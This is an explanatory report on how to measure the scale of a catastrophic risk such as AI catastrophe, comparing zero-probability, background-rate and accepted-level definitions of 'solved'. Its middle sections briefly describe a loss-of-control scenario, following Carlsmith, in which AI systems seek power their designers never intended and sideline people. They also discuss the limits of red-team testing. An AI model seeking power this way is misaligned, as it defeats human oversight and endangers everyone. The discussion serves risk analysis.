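# What it means to fully solve a catastrophic risk when measuring its scale

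## How the scale of a problem is defined, and what a risk leaves open

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing the world's problems, such as malaria, nuclear war, and the failure or misuse of advanced AI, to find where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. Most people give money or pick a career without making this comparison, and take up the problem that first caught their attention. Problems differ in size far more than people intuitively realise, so someone who chooses this way may be working on something that could never have mattered much.

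*Want to do good?*, a beginner's guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives an everyday example of why scale matters. In 2005 the BBC suggested that Britons could help keep the lights on by unplugging their phone chargers. The Cambridge physicist David MacKay calculated that if everyone did this permanently, Britain would save at most 0.01% of its personal power use. Home insulation could easily save 750 times as much. A campaign that persuades a tenth of its audience achieves a tenth of the possible benefit, so the size of the problem limits how much the campaign can achieve.

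People who compare problems usually define a problem's scale as the good that solving all of it would do. This definition is clear enough for phone chargers or a disease. It is less clear for a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen, because effort can only make the catastrophe less likely, and somebody has to decide how unlikely it must become before the problem counts as solved.

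### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the fuller method, in which scale is one of three factors. Solvability, which many authors call tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve on average. 80,000 Hours uses a doubling. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one extra dollar or worker provides, so it depends on how much the problem already receives. For example, a thousand dollars adds a tenth to a budget of ten thousand dollars but almost nothing to a budget of ten billion.

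Written as ratios, following the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the factors are:

- scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar or worker

When the three factors are multiplied, the share of the problem solved cancels because it appears once in a denominator and once in a numerator. The proportional increase in resources cancels for the same reason. The result is the good done per extra dollar or worker, which is what a donor wants to know.

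Suppose, for example, that completely solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, that doubling spending on it would solve 10% of it, and that spending is currently $10 million a year. An extra $100,000 would raise spending by 1%. If progress is roughly proportional to spending over this range, the extra money would solve 0.1% of the problem and do 1 unit of good.

The framework was much looser at first and had no formula. The EA Forum entry credits it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a research project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) announced a search for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to the importance and tractability of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, indirectly introduced a formula in December 2014.

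Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked whether a lone funder should spend an extra dollar on a research problem now or a year later. Let z be the total resources spent on the problem so far, and suppose that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar has an expected benefit of kB/z. B corresponds to scale, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the informal framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework was sound.

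Two years later, in a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) expressed the three ratios using calculus and conceded that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, because it takes one quantity and inserts terms that cancel. The practical case for it is that the factors are easier to estimate than the whole. But the terms only cancel if "the problem" means the same thing each time it appears. 80,000 Hours notes in passing that scale could equally be defined by solving 10% of a problem, as long as the other factors are defined to match. Under the right conditions, then, changing what counts as solving "all of it" does not change the final answer.

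It does not disappear for anyone who looks at scale alone or gives it more weight than the other factors. According to *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs, has come over the past decade to put significantly more weight on importance, its word for scale, and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to judge a few years ahead.

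### Scoring scale in points

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale because they differ so widely on each factor. Every two points represent a factor of ten, and readers add the three scores instead of multiplying the raw quantities. In the data that 80,000 Hours uses, cancer accounts for 8% of the world's ill-health and malaria for 2.7%. This ratio of about three corresponds to a difference of roughly one point.

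To put unlike problems on one list, the scale rubric lines up several yardsticks, among them world economic output, the incomes of the poorest two billion people, years of healthy life, and the risk of extinction. A selection of its rows, with the extinction column and the examples that 80,000 Hours supplies:

| Scale score | Reduction in the risk of extinction | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
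| 16 | 10% | "Eliminate the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics" |
| 14 | 1% | "Eliminate extreme poverty" |
| 12 | 0.1% | "Cure cancer" |
| 8 | 0.001% | "Eliminate land use restrictions in major US cities" |
| 4 | 0.00001% | "Identify all risky asteroids" |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | "Save 3 lives" |

A problem's score is the highest it gets on any yardstick. Curing cancer scores 12 points because it would save a hundred million years of healthy life annually, which 80,000 Hours treats as worth about as much as a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours admits that such exchange rates are judgement calls. It also warns that its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date with its latest thinking, though it stands by the broad ideas.

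A risk scores 28 in total if it gets 16 points for scale (solving it would bring a 10% reduction in risk), 4 for solvability (doubling the effort would solve 1% of it) and 8 for neglectedness (a hundred people work on it full time). One more person increases the staff by 1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and so reduces the risk by 0.01% of 10%, or 0.001%. This matches the figure for a total of 28 in 80,000 Hours' conversion table.

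80,000 Hours has used this arithmetic to rank diseases and risks together. Its 2016 scores implied that risks from AI were over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. 80,000 Hours believes the true differences between problems are smaller than the largest ones its scores suggest. It treats a lead of four points or more as reasonable grounds for confidence and a lead of three or fewer as a close call.

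### Why a disease has an end and a probability does not

Fully solving malaria has a clear meaning. Nobody would carry the parasite or fall ill from it, and health workers could in principle check this. Solving half of the problem is also clear, since it means halving the illness. The research problems in Cotton-Barratt's early models have a definite endpoint too. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which Cotton-Barratt published in July 2014, assumes that a problem is completely solved once resources reach some threshold. That assumption suits a cipher or a vaccine. It also suits nuclear fusion, a worked example in the December piece, where B is the world's yearly gain from having fusion.

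A risk has no clear moment at which it is solved. If effort lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, nothing visible happens, and nothing about 4% shows whether it is the end point or a stage on the way to 3%. A century without disaster would not show whether the risk had been solved, because a world with a 10% risk would also come through unharmed nine times out of ten.

The rubric's examples imply two different standards for fully solving a risk, both reasonable to score. The 16-point example eliminates two risks, which on a plain reading means reducing the probability of each to zero. The asteroid example describes a task that is complete once astronomers have catalogued every dangerous object, regardless of any danger that remains.

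80,000 Hours observes that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones ("combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health") and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by changing its scope. It advises describing the scope carefully, by listing the diseases and countries included. For a risk, such a list is not enough. Two people can agree on which events would count as an AI catastrophe and on the probability of one, but still disagree about scale because they have different ideas of what would count as solving the problem. They may then disagree about solvability as well, since 80,000 Hours' detailed definition is based on the fraction of the *remaining* problem that doubling the effort would solve.

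### Putting the risk into symbols

The catastrophes at issue are existential, and the most familiar kind is human extinction, or at least premature extinction, since everything dies out eventually. Greaves (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, finds this definition too narrow in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, because some outcomes would be about as bad without killing everyone, such as a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors at subsistence level and from which technological civilisation never recovers, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Greaves considers a wider definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average value across the ways the future might go, weighted by probability. "Large" is deliberately vague; Greaves suggests 90%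 and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

This report uses that wider sense from here on, but it is vague about how destructive an event must be to count as a catastrophe. A 50% threshold includes more events than a 90% threshold, so the probability of catastrophe is at least as high, but the additional events are less destructive. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to use the same threshold for the probability and the loss.

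Three quantities describe the problem. The starting risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period if nobody makes any further effort. The value at stake, V, is the value lost if the catastrophe happens. The end level, e, is the probability at which the problem counts as fully solved.

For a running example, take an AI catastrophe with a starting risk of 10% this century and a value at stake of 100 units. The 10% is illustrative, a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy, and the units have no meaning beyond comparison with one another. The expected loss at the outset is p × V, or 10 units. Once effort has brought the probability down to e, the expected loss is e × V. The good that comes of solving the problem is the difference between the two:

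scale = (p − e) × V

With V fixed, each percentage point of risk removed in the example is worth 1 unit. The benefit does not jump or level off at any probability on the way to zero, so it does not indicate where to stop.

A fall in risk can be stated as an absolute or a relative reduction, and the two are easy to confuse. An absolute reduction is the fall in percentage points, while a relative reduction is the fall as a fraction of the starting risk. A fall from 10% to 8% is an absolute reduction of 2 points and a relative reduction of 20%. A programme that lowers a different risk from 1% to 0.8% also achieves a relative reduction of 20%, but an absolute reduction of only 0.2 points. If 100 units are at stake in both cases, the first reduction is worth 2 units and the second 0.2. The value of cutting a risk by a fifth therefore cannot be calculated without the starting risk.

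80,000 Hours applies the same scheme to uncertain projects, giving a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it. In the running example, a project that has a one-in-ten chance of eliminating the risk and otherwise has no effect lowers the probability from 10% to 9%, a reduction of 1 percentage point.

The rubric does not specify whether the percentages in its extinction column are absolute or relative. If the 10% in the top row is absolute, the running example earns 16 points only when the entire 10% risk is eliminated. If it is relative, reducing the risk from 10% to 9% is enough. The absolute reading is more likely, because the column's heading gives "increase in the expected value of the future" as an equivalent. If the catastrophe would destroy all of the future's value, eliminating the 10% risk adds a tenth of that value, while reducing the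 risk to 9% adds a hundredth.

That leaves e. The running example has a scale of 10 units if e is zero, 5 units if e is 5%, and a single unit if e is 9%, with no change in anyone's opinion about how dangerous AI is. Three candidates for its value are in play:

- **Zero:** the problem counts as solved only when the probability of catastrophe is nil, so e = 0 and scale is the whole of p × V.
- **A background rate:** the problem counts as solved when the probability has fallen to some level that people take as normal, so e is that level and scale covers only the excess above it.
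- **The irreducible remainder:** the problem counts as solved when effort has removed everything it could remove, so that if φ is the reducible share of the starting risk, e = (1 − φ) × p and scale is φ × p × V.

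## Solved as zero probability

On the simplest reading, a risk is fully solved when the probability of catastrophe is zero. Scale is then the full expected loss, p × V, which is 10 units in the running example. A programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% gains 2 of those units, so it solves a fifth of the problem.

Most people assume, without deciding to, that solving a risk means reducing its probability to zero. 80,000 Hours compares cancer with malaria by asking how much ill-health would disappear if "we got rid of all cancer", and anyone used to that question will ask what it would be worth to get rid of all the risk from AI.

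### The case for measuring from zero

Measuring from zero takes fewer guesses. An assessor needs only p and V, whereas any other end level also requires a judgement about how much risk is normal or how much risk effort could remove. The advantage is modest, because the starting risk is itself a forecast, and informed people disagree widely about it.

Measuring from zero also applies the same standard to every problem. If malaria counts as solved when nobody falls ill, a risk should count as solved when the catastrophe cannot happen. An assessor who measured malaria from zero and AI from 5% would halve the scale of AI in the running example, for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI is. But a search cannot confirm that a risk has zero probability, as it can confirm that a disease has zero cases. The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 because health workers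 had searched for cases and found none.

The best argument for defining "solved" as zero probability is that it gives an upper bound on the value of the work. Preventing a catastrophe cannot avert more than the whole expected loss, so the work can gain at most p × V, leaving aside any side benefits. This bound helps rule out problems that matter less. If a second risk has a starting probability of 0.001% and the same 100 units at stake, eliminating it would be worth 0.001 units. Removing just a hundredth of the 10% AI risk would be worth 0.1 units, a hundred times as much, and the assessor can work this out without knowing how tractable the second risk is. The bound helps less in choosing between two problems that both have large bounds, because the one with the higher bound may be the one that nobody can do anything about.

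### Whether anyone could know that the chance is zero

The obvious complaint is that zero is out of reach. Whether that is true depends on what kind of probability p is.

A chance is a feature of the world, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die lands on four. A credence is a person's degree of confidence, given what that person knows. The two can easily differ. A coin with heads on both sides has no chance of landing tails, but someone who has only seen it land heads ten times should not be certain that it can't land tails, since a fair coin also lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries.

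The true chance of an AI catastrophe could be zero, either because some safeguard works perfectly or because the catastrophe was never possible. But nobody can observe the chance of an event that happens at most once, so the p in a scale score is somebody's credence, and a credence of zero is much harder to justify.

To update on a piece of evidence, a person multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the odds that the world is dangerous start above zero, and a dangerous world could have produced the same evidence, the odds stay above zero however many times the person updates.

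Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to pose a 10% risk of disaster every century or no risk at all. A century without disaster has a 90% probability under the first hypothesis and is certain under the second, so it moves the odds on danger from 1:1 to 0.9:1 and lowers the person's credence in danger from 50% to about 47%. It would take 21 safe centuries in a row to bring that credence below 10%. A credence of exactly zero has the opposite problem, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero and no evidence of danger could ever raise it.

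Software testers can collect evidence faster than one century at a time, but they face the same limit. If a program runs n times on independent inputs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that showing by this method that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion clean runs.

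Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar statistics to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into producing harmful output. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000. Someone who began evenly divided between the two rates would still give the worse one a probability of about 44%. Kaur recommends sharper tests over longer ones. If a testing campaign would catch a dangerous model nine times in ten and raise a false alarm about a safe one only one time in ten, a single clean campaign carries as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. It would lower a 50% credence that the model is dangerous to 10%.

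Another experiment accidentally showed that a chance of failure above zero can produce a record with no failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models behave when their tools occasionally fail. The experimenters set the failure rates themselves, and the lowest three were one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000. No tool failed in any of the 90 batches of trials at these rates. Even at one in 1,000, a batch of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failure, so a batch without failures was the expected result.

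Proof can do better than sampling where it applies. If a proof rules out failure on 99.9% of a program's inputs, testers only have to sample the remaining 0.1%, and could support the one-in-a-billion claim with about three million clean runs there instead of three billion. But a program can provably meet its specification and still fail in ways that matter, because the specification may not exclude them all. An AI catastrophe would also involve governments, companies and criminals, for whom nobody has written a specification.

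So a justified credence of zero is probably unattainable. This is less of a problem for the zero reading than it might seem, because a reference point does not have to be attainable. Physicists measure temperature from absolute zero, although no laboratory has ever reached it, and health statisticians measure some burdens from a theoretical minimum that may be unreachable in practice. The fall from 10% to 8% is worth 2 units whichever reference point the assessor uses.

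If the lowest credence anyone could ever justify were one in a million, using it instead of zero would lower the scale of the running example only from 10 units to 9.9999. The complaint matters only if no effort could remove a substantial part of the 10%, and the problem then is irreducible risk rather than the difficulty of being certain. Someone who measures from zero has to account for irreducible risk under solvability, so they leave it out if they rank problems by scale alone.

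### What would have to happen for AI risk to reach zero

The arithmetic works even if nobody can describe a world without AI risk, but trying to describe one shows how much e = 0 requires. Reaching e = 0 would take more than solving the alignment problem (roughly, getting AI systems to behave as people intend), which is where many people would start.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. Carlsmith counts a loss of control as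 failure and separates three ways of avoiding it, according to whether anyone builds superintelligent agents and whether people can safely use them. The last column of the table adds what could still go wrong.

| Outcome | Superintelligent agents | Safe use of their main abilities | Remaining sources of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | Nobody has built them | None to use | Someone builds them later; people misuse weaker systems |
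| Handling it | They exist | Only for some tasks, or in tight confinement | Someone uses them outside those limits; people misuse them |
| Solving it | They exist | Yes | People misuse them; successors are harder to control; other developers are reckless |

Even the bottom row is far from zero. Under Carlsmith's definition, a developer can solve the alignment problem while a rogue AI built by somebody else is already loose, or while less careful competitors race ahead. The definition is deliberately weak. It does not require safety to be permanent, or even to last for the first few decades after superintelligence arrives, and Carlsmith thinks that demanding permanence means trying to control the future too tightly. Carlsmith hopes that people who have solved the problem in this weak sense will have safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next. That is a sensible goal for a research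 programme, but zero probability over a century requires decades of safety that the definition leaves out.

Zero probability also requires an end to misuse, which Carlsmith's Safety does not cover. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI obeys, it has not gone rogue, because it is doing what its designers intended. But the victims are harmed just as much, so a scale score for AI catastrophe has to include them.

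For illustration, the 10% risk in the running example could be split into 6 percentage points for loss of control over the first superintelligent systems, 2 for misuse and 2 for later systems, assuming that at most one of these catastrophes can happen. Complete technical success with the first systems would then lower the risk from 10% to 4%, a gain of 6 units. Under the zero reading, the problem would be 60% solved, although the researchers had done everything they set out to do.

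Never building superintelligent agents seems a more direct way to reach zero probability, since an agent that doesn't exist can't cause a catastrophe. But this works only if nobody builds one anywhere for the whole period. When Carlsmith wrote, the world was still avoiding the problem in this sense, yet people still worried about the coming decades. If one company or country stops alone, the risk from those that continue remains.

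In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith imagines two rival countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if one country gets to superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Restraint removes most of the risk, but the 10% that remains is as large as the risk at the start of the running example. Carlsmith favours building up the ability to slow down, but warns that international restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground, and that these drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the gain in safety even while considerable risk remains.

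A permanent ban on superintelligent AI would also give up its potential benefits. Carlsmith's examples include curing diseases, ending poverty and helping people to manage other existential risks. Suppose those benefits are worth 15 units in expectation. A ban that worked perfectly would gain the 10 units of avoided catastrophe and lose the 15, leaving the world 5 units worse off with the AI problem "fully solved". The formula for scale leaves out this loss because it includes only the catastrophe. If the lost benefits made up most of the value of humanity's future, the ban would itself be an existential catastrophe on the wide definition that Greaves considers.

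The loss may be smaller than that. Carlsmith notes that people might get much of the benefit from narrower AI systems, or from enhanced human minds, without building superintelligent agents. Still, e = 0 both in a world where AI is safe and useful and in a world where it does not exist, so an assessor needs a separate estimate of the benefits to judge which world is worth aiming for.

### Whether the last step is worth more than the others

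Many people feel that eliminating a risk is better than shrinking it, even when the reduction is the same size. If they are right, the formula for scale is wrong, because it gives the step from 1% to zero the same value, 1 unit, as the step from 10% to 9%.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrated this feeling in *Prospect Theory* (1979) with an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed from a six-chamber revolver. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although each removal lowers the chance of death by a sixth. Kahneman and Tversky observed that economic reasoning favors paying more in the four-bullet case, because money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

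The economist Steven Landsburg worked through a variant in *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on his blog, The Big Questions. It compares removing both bullets from a gun loaded with two to removing one bullet from a gun loaded with four, for a player who has no heirs and no use for money after death.

1. Two bullets in six chambers are as dangerous as one bullet in three chambers, so the player should pay the same to empty either gun.
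2. Now add a coin toss. On heads an executioner kills the player, and on tails the player faces the three-chamber gun. The price of removing its bullet should not change, because the payment only matters to the player on tails, and on tails the situation is the same as before.
3. With the toss included, the chance of death is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or two thirds, and removing the bullet lowers it to a half. Going from four bullets to three in a six-chamber gun does exactly the same.

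The player should therefore pay as much to remove one bullet of four as to remove both of two, with no premium for reaching zero. This holds even though removing the one bullet lowers the probability of death by one sixth and removing both lowers it by one third.

If the loss from a catastrophe, V, is fixed, equal falls in its probability remove equal amounts of expected loss. A scale score depends on that reduction, not on how much a frightened person would pay for it. Someone who places extra value on reaching zero will prefer a one-in-ten chance of eliminating a 10% risk to a sure cut from 10% to 9%, although both options leave the world with a 9% chance of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours scores the two options equally but acknowledges that people who dislike risk may not value them equally.

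There is good evidence that people pay the premium, at least in surveys. *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper examined either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet bowl cleaner and was told that it caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers said how much more they would pay for safer versions. The table shows the average extra payment for each successive cut of five injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

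| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Cleaner, no young children | Cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Standard economic theory predicts that each step will be worth a little less than the one before, partly because the shopper has less money left. The second step fits that prediction, but in each of the four groups, between 59% and 75% of shoppers valued the third step more than the second, and at most 11% valued it less. The shoppers were not spending real money, which is a reason to trust the dollar amounts less than the pattern.

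Viscusi and colleagues considered three explanations. Removing a risk entirely might spare people the worry and effort of thinking about it. People might overestimate small risks, and therefore how much they gain from removing them. Or, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed, people might judge the risk correctly but give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions, while giving zero probability no weight. Someone who weighs a 1% risk as if it were 5% will value eliminating it as if the risk had fallen by five percentage points.

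The survey offers some evidence against the worry explanation. If peace of mind were the main attraction, shoppers should have offered more to remove both risks together than the sum of their offers to remove each alone. Insecticide buyers without young children offered $3.78 to remove both, slightly less than the $3.90 sum of their separate offers ($2.05 and $1.85). Viscusi and colleagues therefore favoured explanations tied to the particular risk, such as overestimating low probabilities. If overestimation drives the premium, the premium is a mistake, and an assessor should not include it in a scale score.

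Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, found that some respondents preferred to eliminate one risk completely even when other plans would prevent more cases of cancer. They mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and waste-policy experts. In one question, leaking landfills would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in a larger city and 4 in a smaller one. Two of the clean-up plans prevented 6 cases a year. A third cleaned up the smaller city's landfill completely but, in one version of the question, prevented only 5 cases in total. It should have come last because it prevented the fewest cases, but 42% of respondents to that version ranked it higher, and 11% ranked it first.

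Carelessness could account for much of the 42%, since a respondent who ranked the three plans at random would fail to put the worst one last two times out of three. Baron and colleagues called their conclusions about bias tentative because they could not tell from a postal questionnaire why people answered as they did. Economists and experts showed the preference least, which is consistent with it being a mistake that training can correct.

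One could defend the premium by appealing to regret. According to the forum post *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a player who dies after refusing to pay enough to remove both of two bullets could have guaranteed survival by paying more, whereas a player facing four bullets might have died anyway. This makes sense of the feeling, but the regret belongs to the person who pays, and it has no obvious place in a measure of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

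A more serious defence of giving extra credit for reaching zero is that small estimates may be unreliable. An expert who says a risk is down to 1% may be badly wrong, whereas removing the cause works whatever the true figure was. That can be a good reason to prefer removal, but it calls for a better estimate of the remaining risk rather than extra credit. If that risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the right figure is 3%, and eliminating it is worth 3 units.

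The strongest defence of requiring zero probability is the practical one that precautions could then end. Countries stopped routine vaccination against smallpox once the disease was gone, and a world with no AI risk could likewise stop paying people to guard against it. An assessor can add this saving as a separate benefit of the last step to zero. But people only stop guarding against a danger when they are confident it has gone, and testing can seldom justify complete confidence. If they would also stop at some low level of risk they were willing to accept, the saving would arrive before the probability reached zero.

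## Solved as a return to a background rate

On this definition, a catastrophic risk is solved once its probability returns to a normal level, even if that level is above zero. People fly, drive and live near volcanoes without regarding the remaining risk as an unsolved problem, and many would treat AI the same way. In the running example, an assessor who takes a 1% chance of catastrophe as normal would count a fall from 10% to 1% as solving the whole problem, and would put its scale at 9 units instead of 10.

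"Normal" has at least three meanings here, and each requires different evidence. The natural rate is the probability that humanity dies out from causes unrelated to human activity, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Researchers can study it using the record of how long humans have survived. The AI-free total is the probability of catastrophe from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, in a world without advanced AI. Measuring it would require forecasting a world that will never exist. An accepted level is a probability that a society has decided to tolerate in return for some benefit, as with nuclear power. Regulators publish such levels for the deaths of individuals and small groups, so the difficulty is deciding whether they also apply to human extinction.

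### How high the natural rate could be

"Background rate" is biologists' term for the rate at which species died out before people interfered. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, observe that recent extinction rates are straightforward to estimate but the background rate is not. They found evidence that it is substantially lower than the rough benchmark researchers had settled on, one extinction per million species a year.

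Humans have not gone extinct, so we cannot estimate our natural extinction rate by counting past extinctions. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead estimated how high the rate could be, given how long humanity has survived. If the yearly rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Setting exp(−200,000μ) equal to one in ten gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out that rate with near certainty.

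A longer record gives a tighter bound, as the table shows. The column for a century converts the yearly figure beside it.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Likely below, per year | Likely below, per century | Almost certainly below, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 |
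| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 |

These are ceilings, and the true rate could be far lower. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, estimates the total natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 0.01%. That is close to the ceiling from the longest record and about a twelfth of the ceiling from the shortest. Ord's estimate includes existential catastrophes other than extinction, so the natural risk of extinction alone should be lower.

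Humanity's long record of survival might be weak evidence that the extinction rate is low, because only a species that has survived long enough to date its fossils can ask how long it has survived. People might find a long record even if the rate were high and their ancestors had been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which early humans must pass some further step, such as language or science, before they can study their own past.

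If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step after a million. Very few lineages would reach the step, but those that did would have reached it unusually early, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years rather than 200,000. In this model, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is.

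The reply fails if the step takes a fixed time of, say, 195,000 years. Every species that developed science would then have a long record, whatever its extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it rules out any early start. They point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The evidence is indirect, since painting is very different from dating fossils, but it suggests that cultural milestones did not happen at fixed times. Other species provide a check that depends less on whether humans were lucky. The highest estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, comes to about 0.02% a century, well within the bound from the 200,000-year record.

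The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history. Some natural dangers have grown, since a disease that once stayed in one valley can now travel by plane. Returning a mixed risk like this to its natural rate is a meaningful goal because it removes only what modern life has added. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had multiplied the danger more than 14 times. At most a fourteenth of the risk would then be natural, so an assessor who measured from the natural rate would leave out very little.

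### Why AI has no earlier rate to return to

AI did not exist during those 200,000 years, so the natural rate of AI catastrophe is zero. The AI-free total also excludes AI catastrophes by definition. For AI risk alone, both meanings therefore set the end level at zero and give a scale of 10 units, as the zero reading does. Someone who wants AI risk returned to the background rate, in either sense, may not realize that this requires eliminating it completely.

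The end level is above zero only when the assessor scores the total risk from all causes. Suppose that risks other than AI amount to 5% this century and that at most one catastrophe can happen. Adding AI's 10% gives a total of 15%. Cutting the total to the 5% that would remain without AI risk is worth 10 units, the same as before. Cutting it to a natural rate of 0.01% is worth 14.99 units, but that also requires ending the danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so this value is no longer the scale of the AI problem.

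The AI-free total is also a poor target if AI makes other dangers smaller. This might happen if, as Carlsmith hopes, superintelligent systems could help people manage other existential risks. Suppose that AI lowers the other risks from 5% to 3% but poses a 10% risk of its own, for a total of 13%. Once work on AI risk has brought the total down to 5%, the level without AI, an assessor using this standard would declare the problem solved, with a scale of 8 units. Yet AI would still pose a 2% risk, and removing it would be worth another 2 units.

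Electricity is a real example of a technology that lowers the risk people faced before it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, discusses it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how the regulator decides which risks to allow. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year in Britain, but it saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines. People don't treat those saved lives as a reason to leave faulty wiring unrepaired.

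### What regulators accept, and what people have proposed for AI

People choose what level of risk to accept, so AI risk considered on its own can count as solved at a level above zero. Regulators of older technologies have chosen accepted levels in several ways.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. For people near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC issued these goals as a policy statement, not a regulation, though they have influenced its regulatory decisions.

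The 0.1% is a share of the risk from other causes, so it does not permit a 0.1% chance of disaster. If other accidents kill one in 2,000 of a reactor's neighbours each year, the limit for reactor accidents is one in two million. If other extinction risks total 5% a century, as assumed above, the same share would limit the risk from AI to 0.005% a century.

HSE sets fixed limits on the yearly risk of death. It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who bear it in the wider interest of society. It calls a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Risks between these limits are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. To show how small 1 in a million is, HSE compares it with the background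 level of risk, its term for the yearly chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

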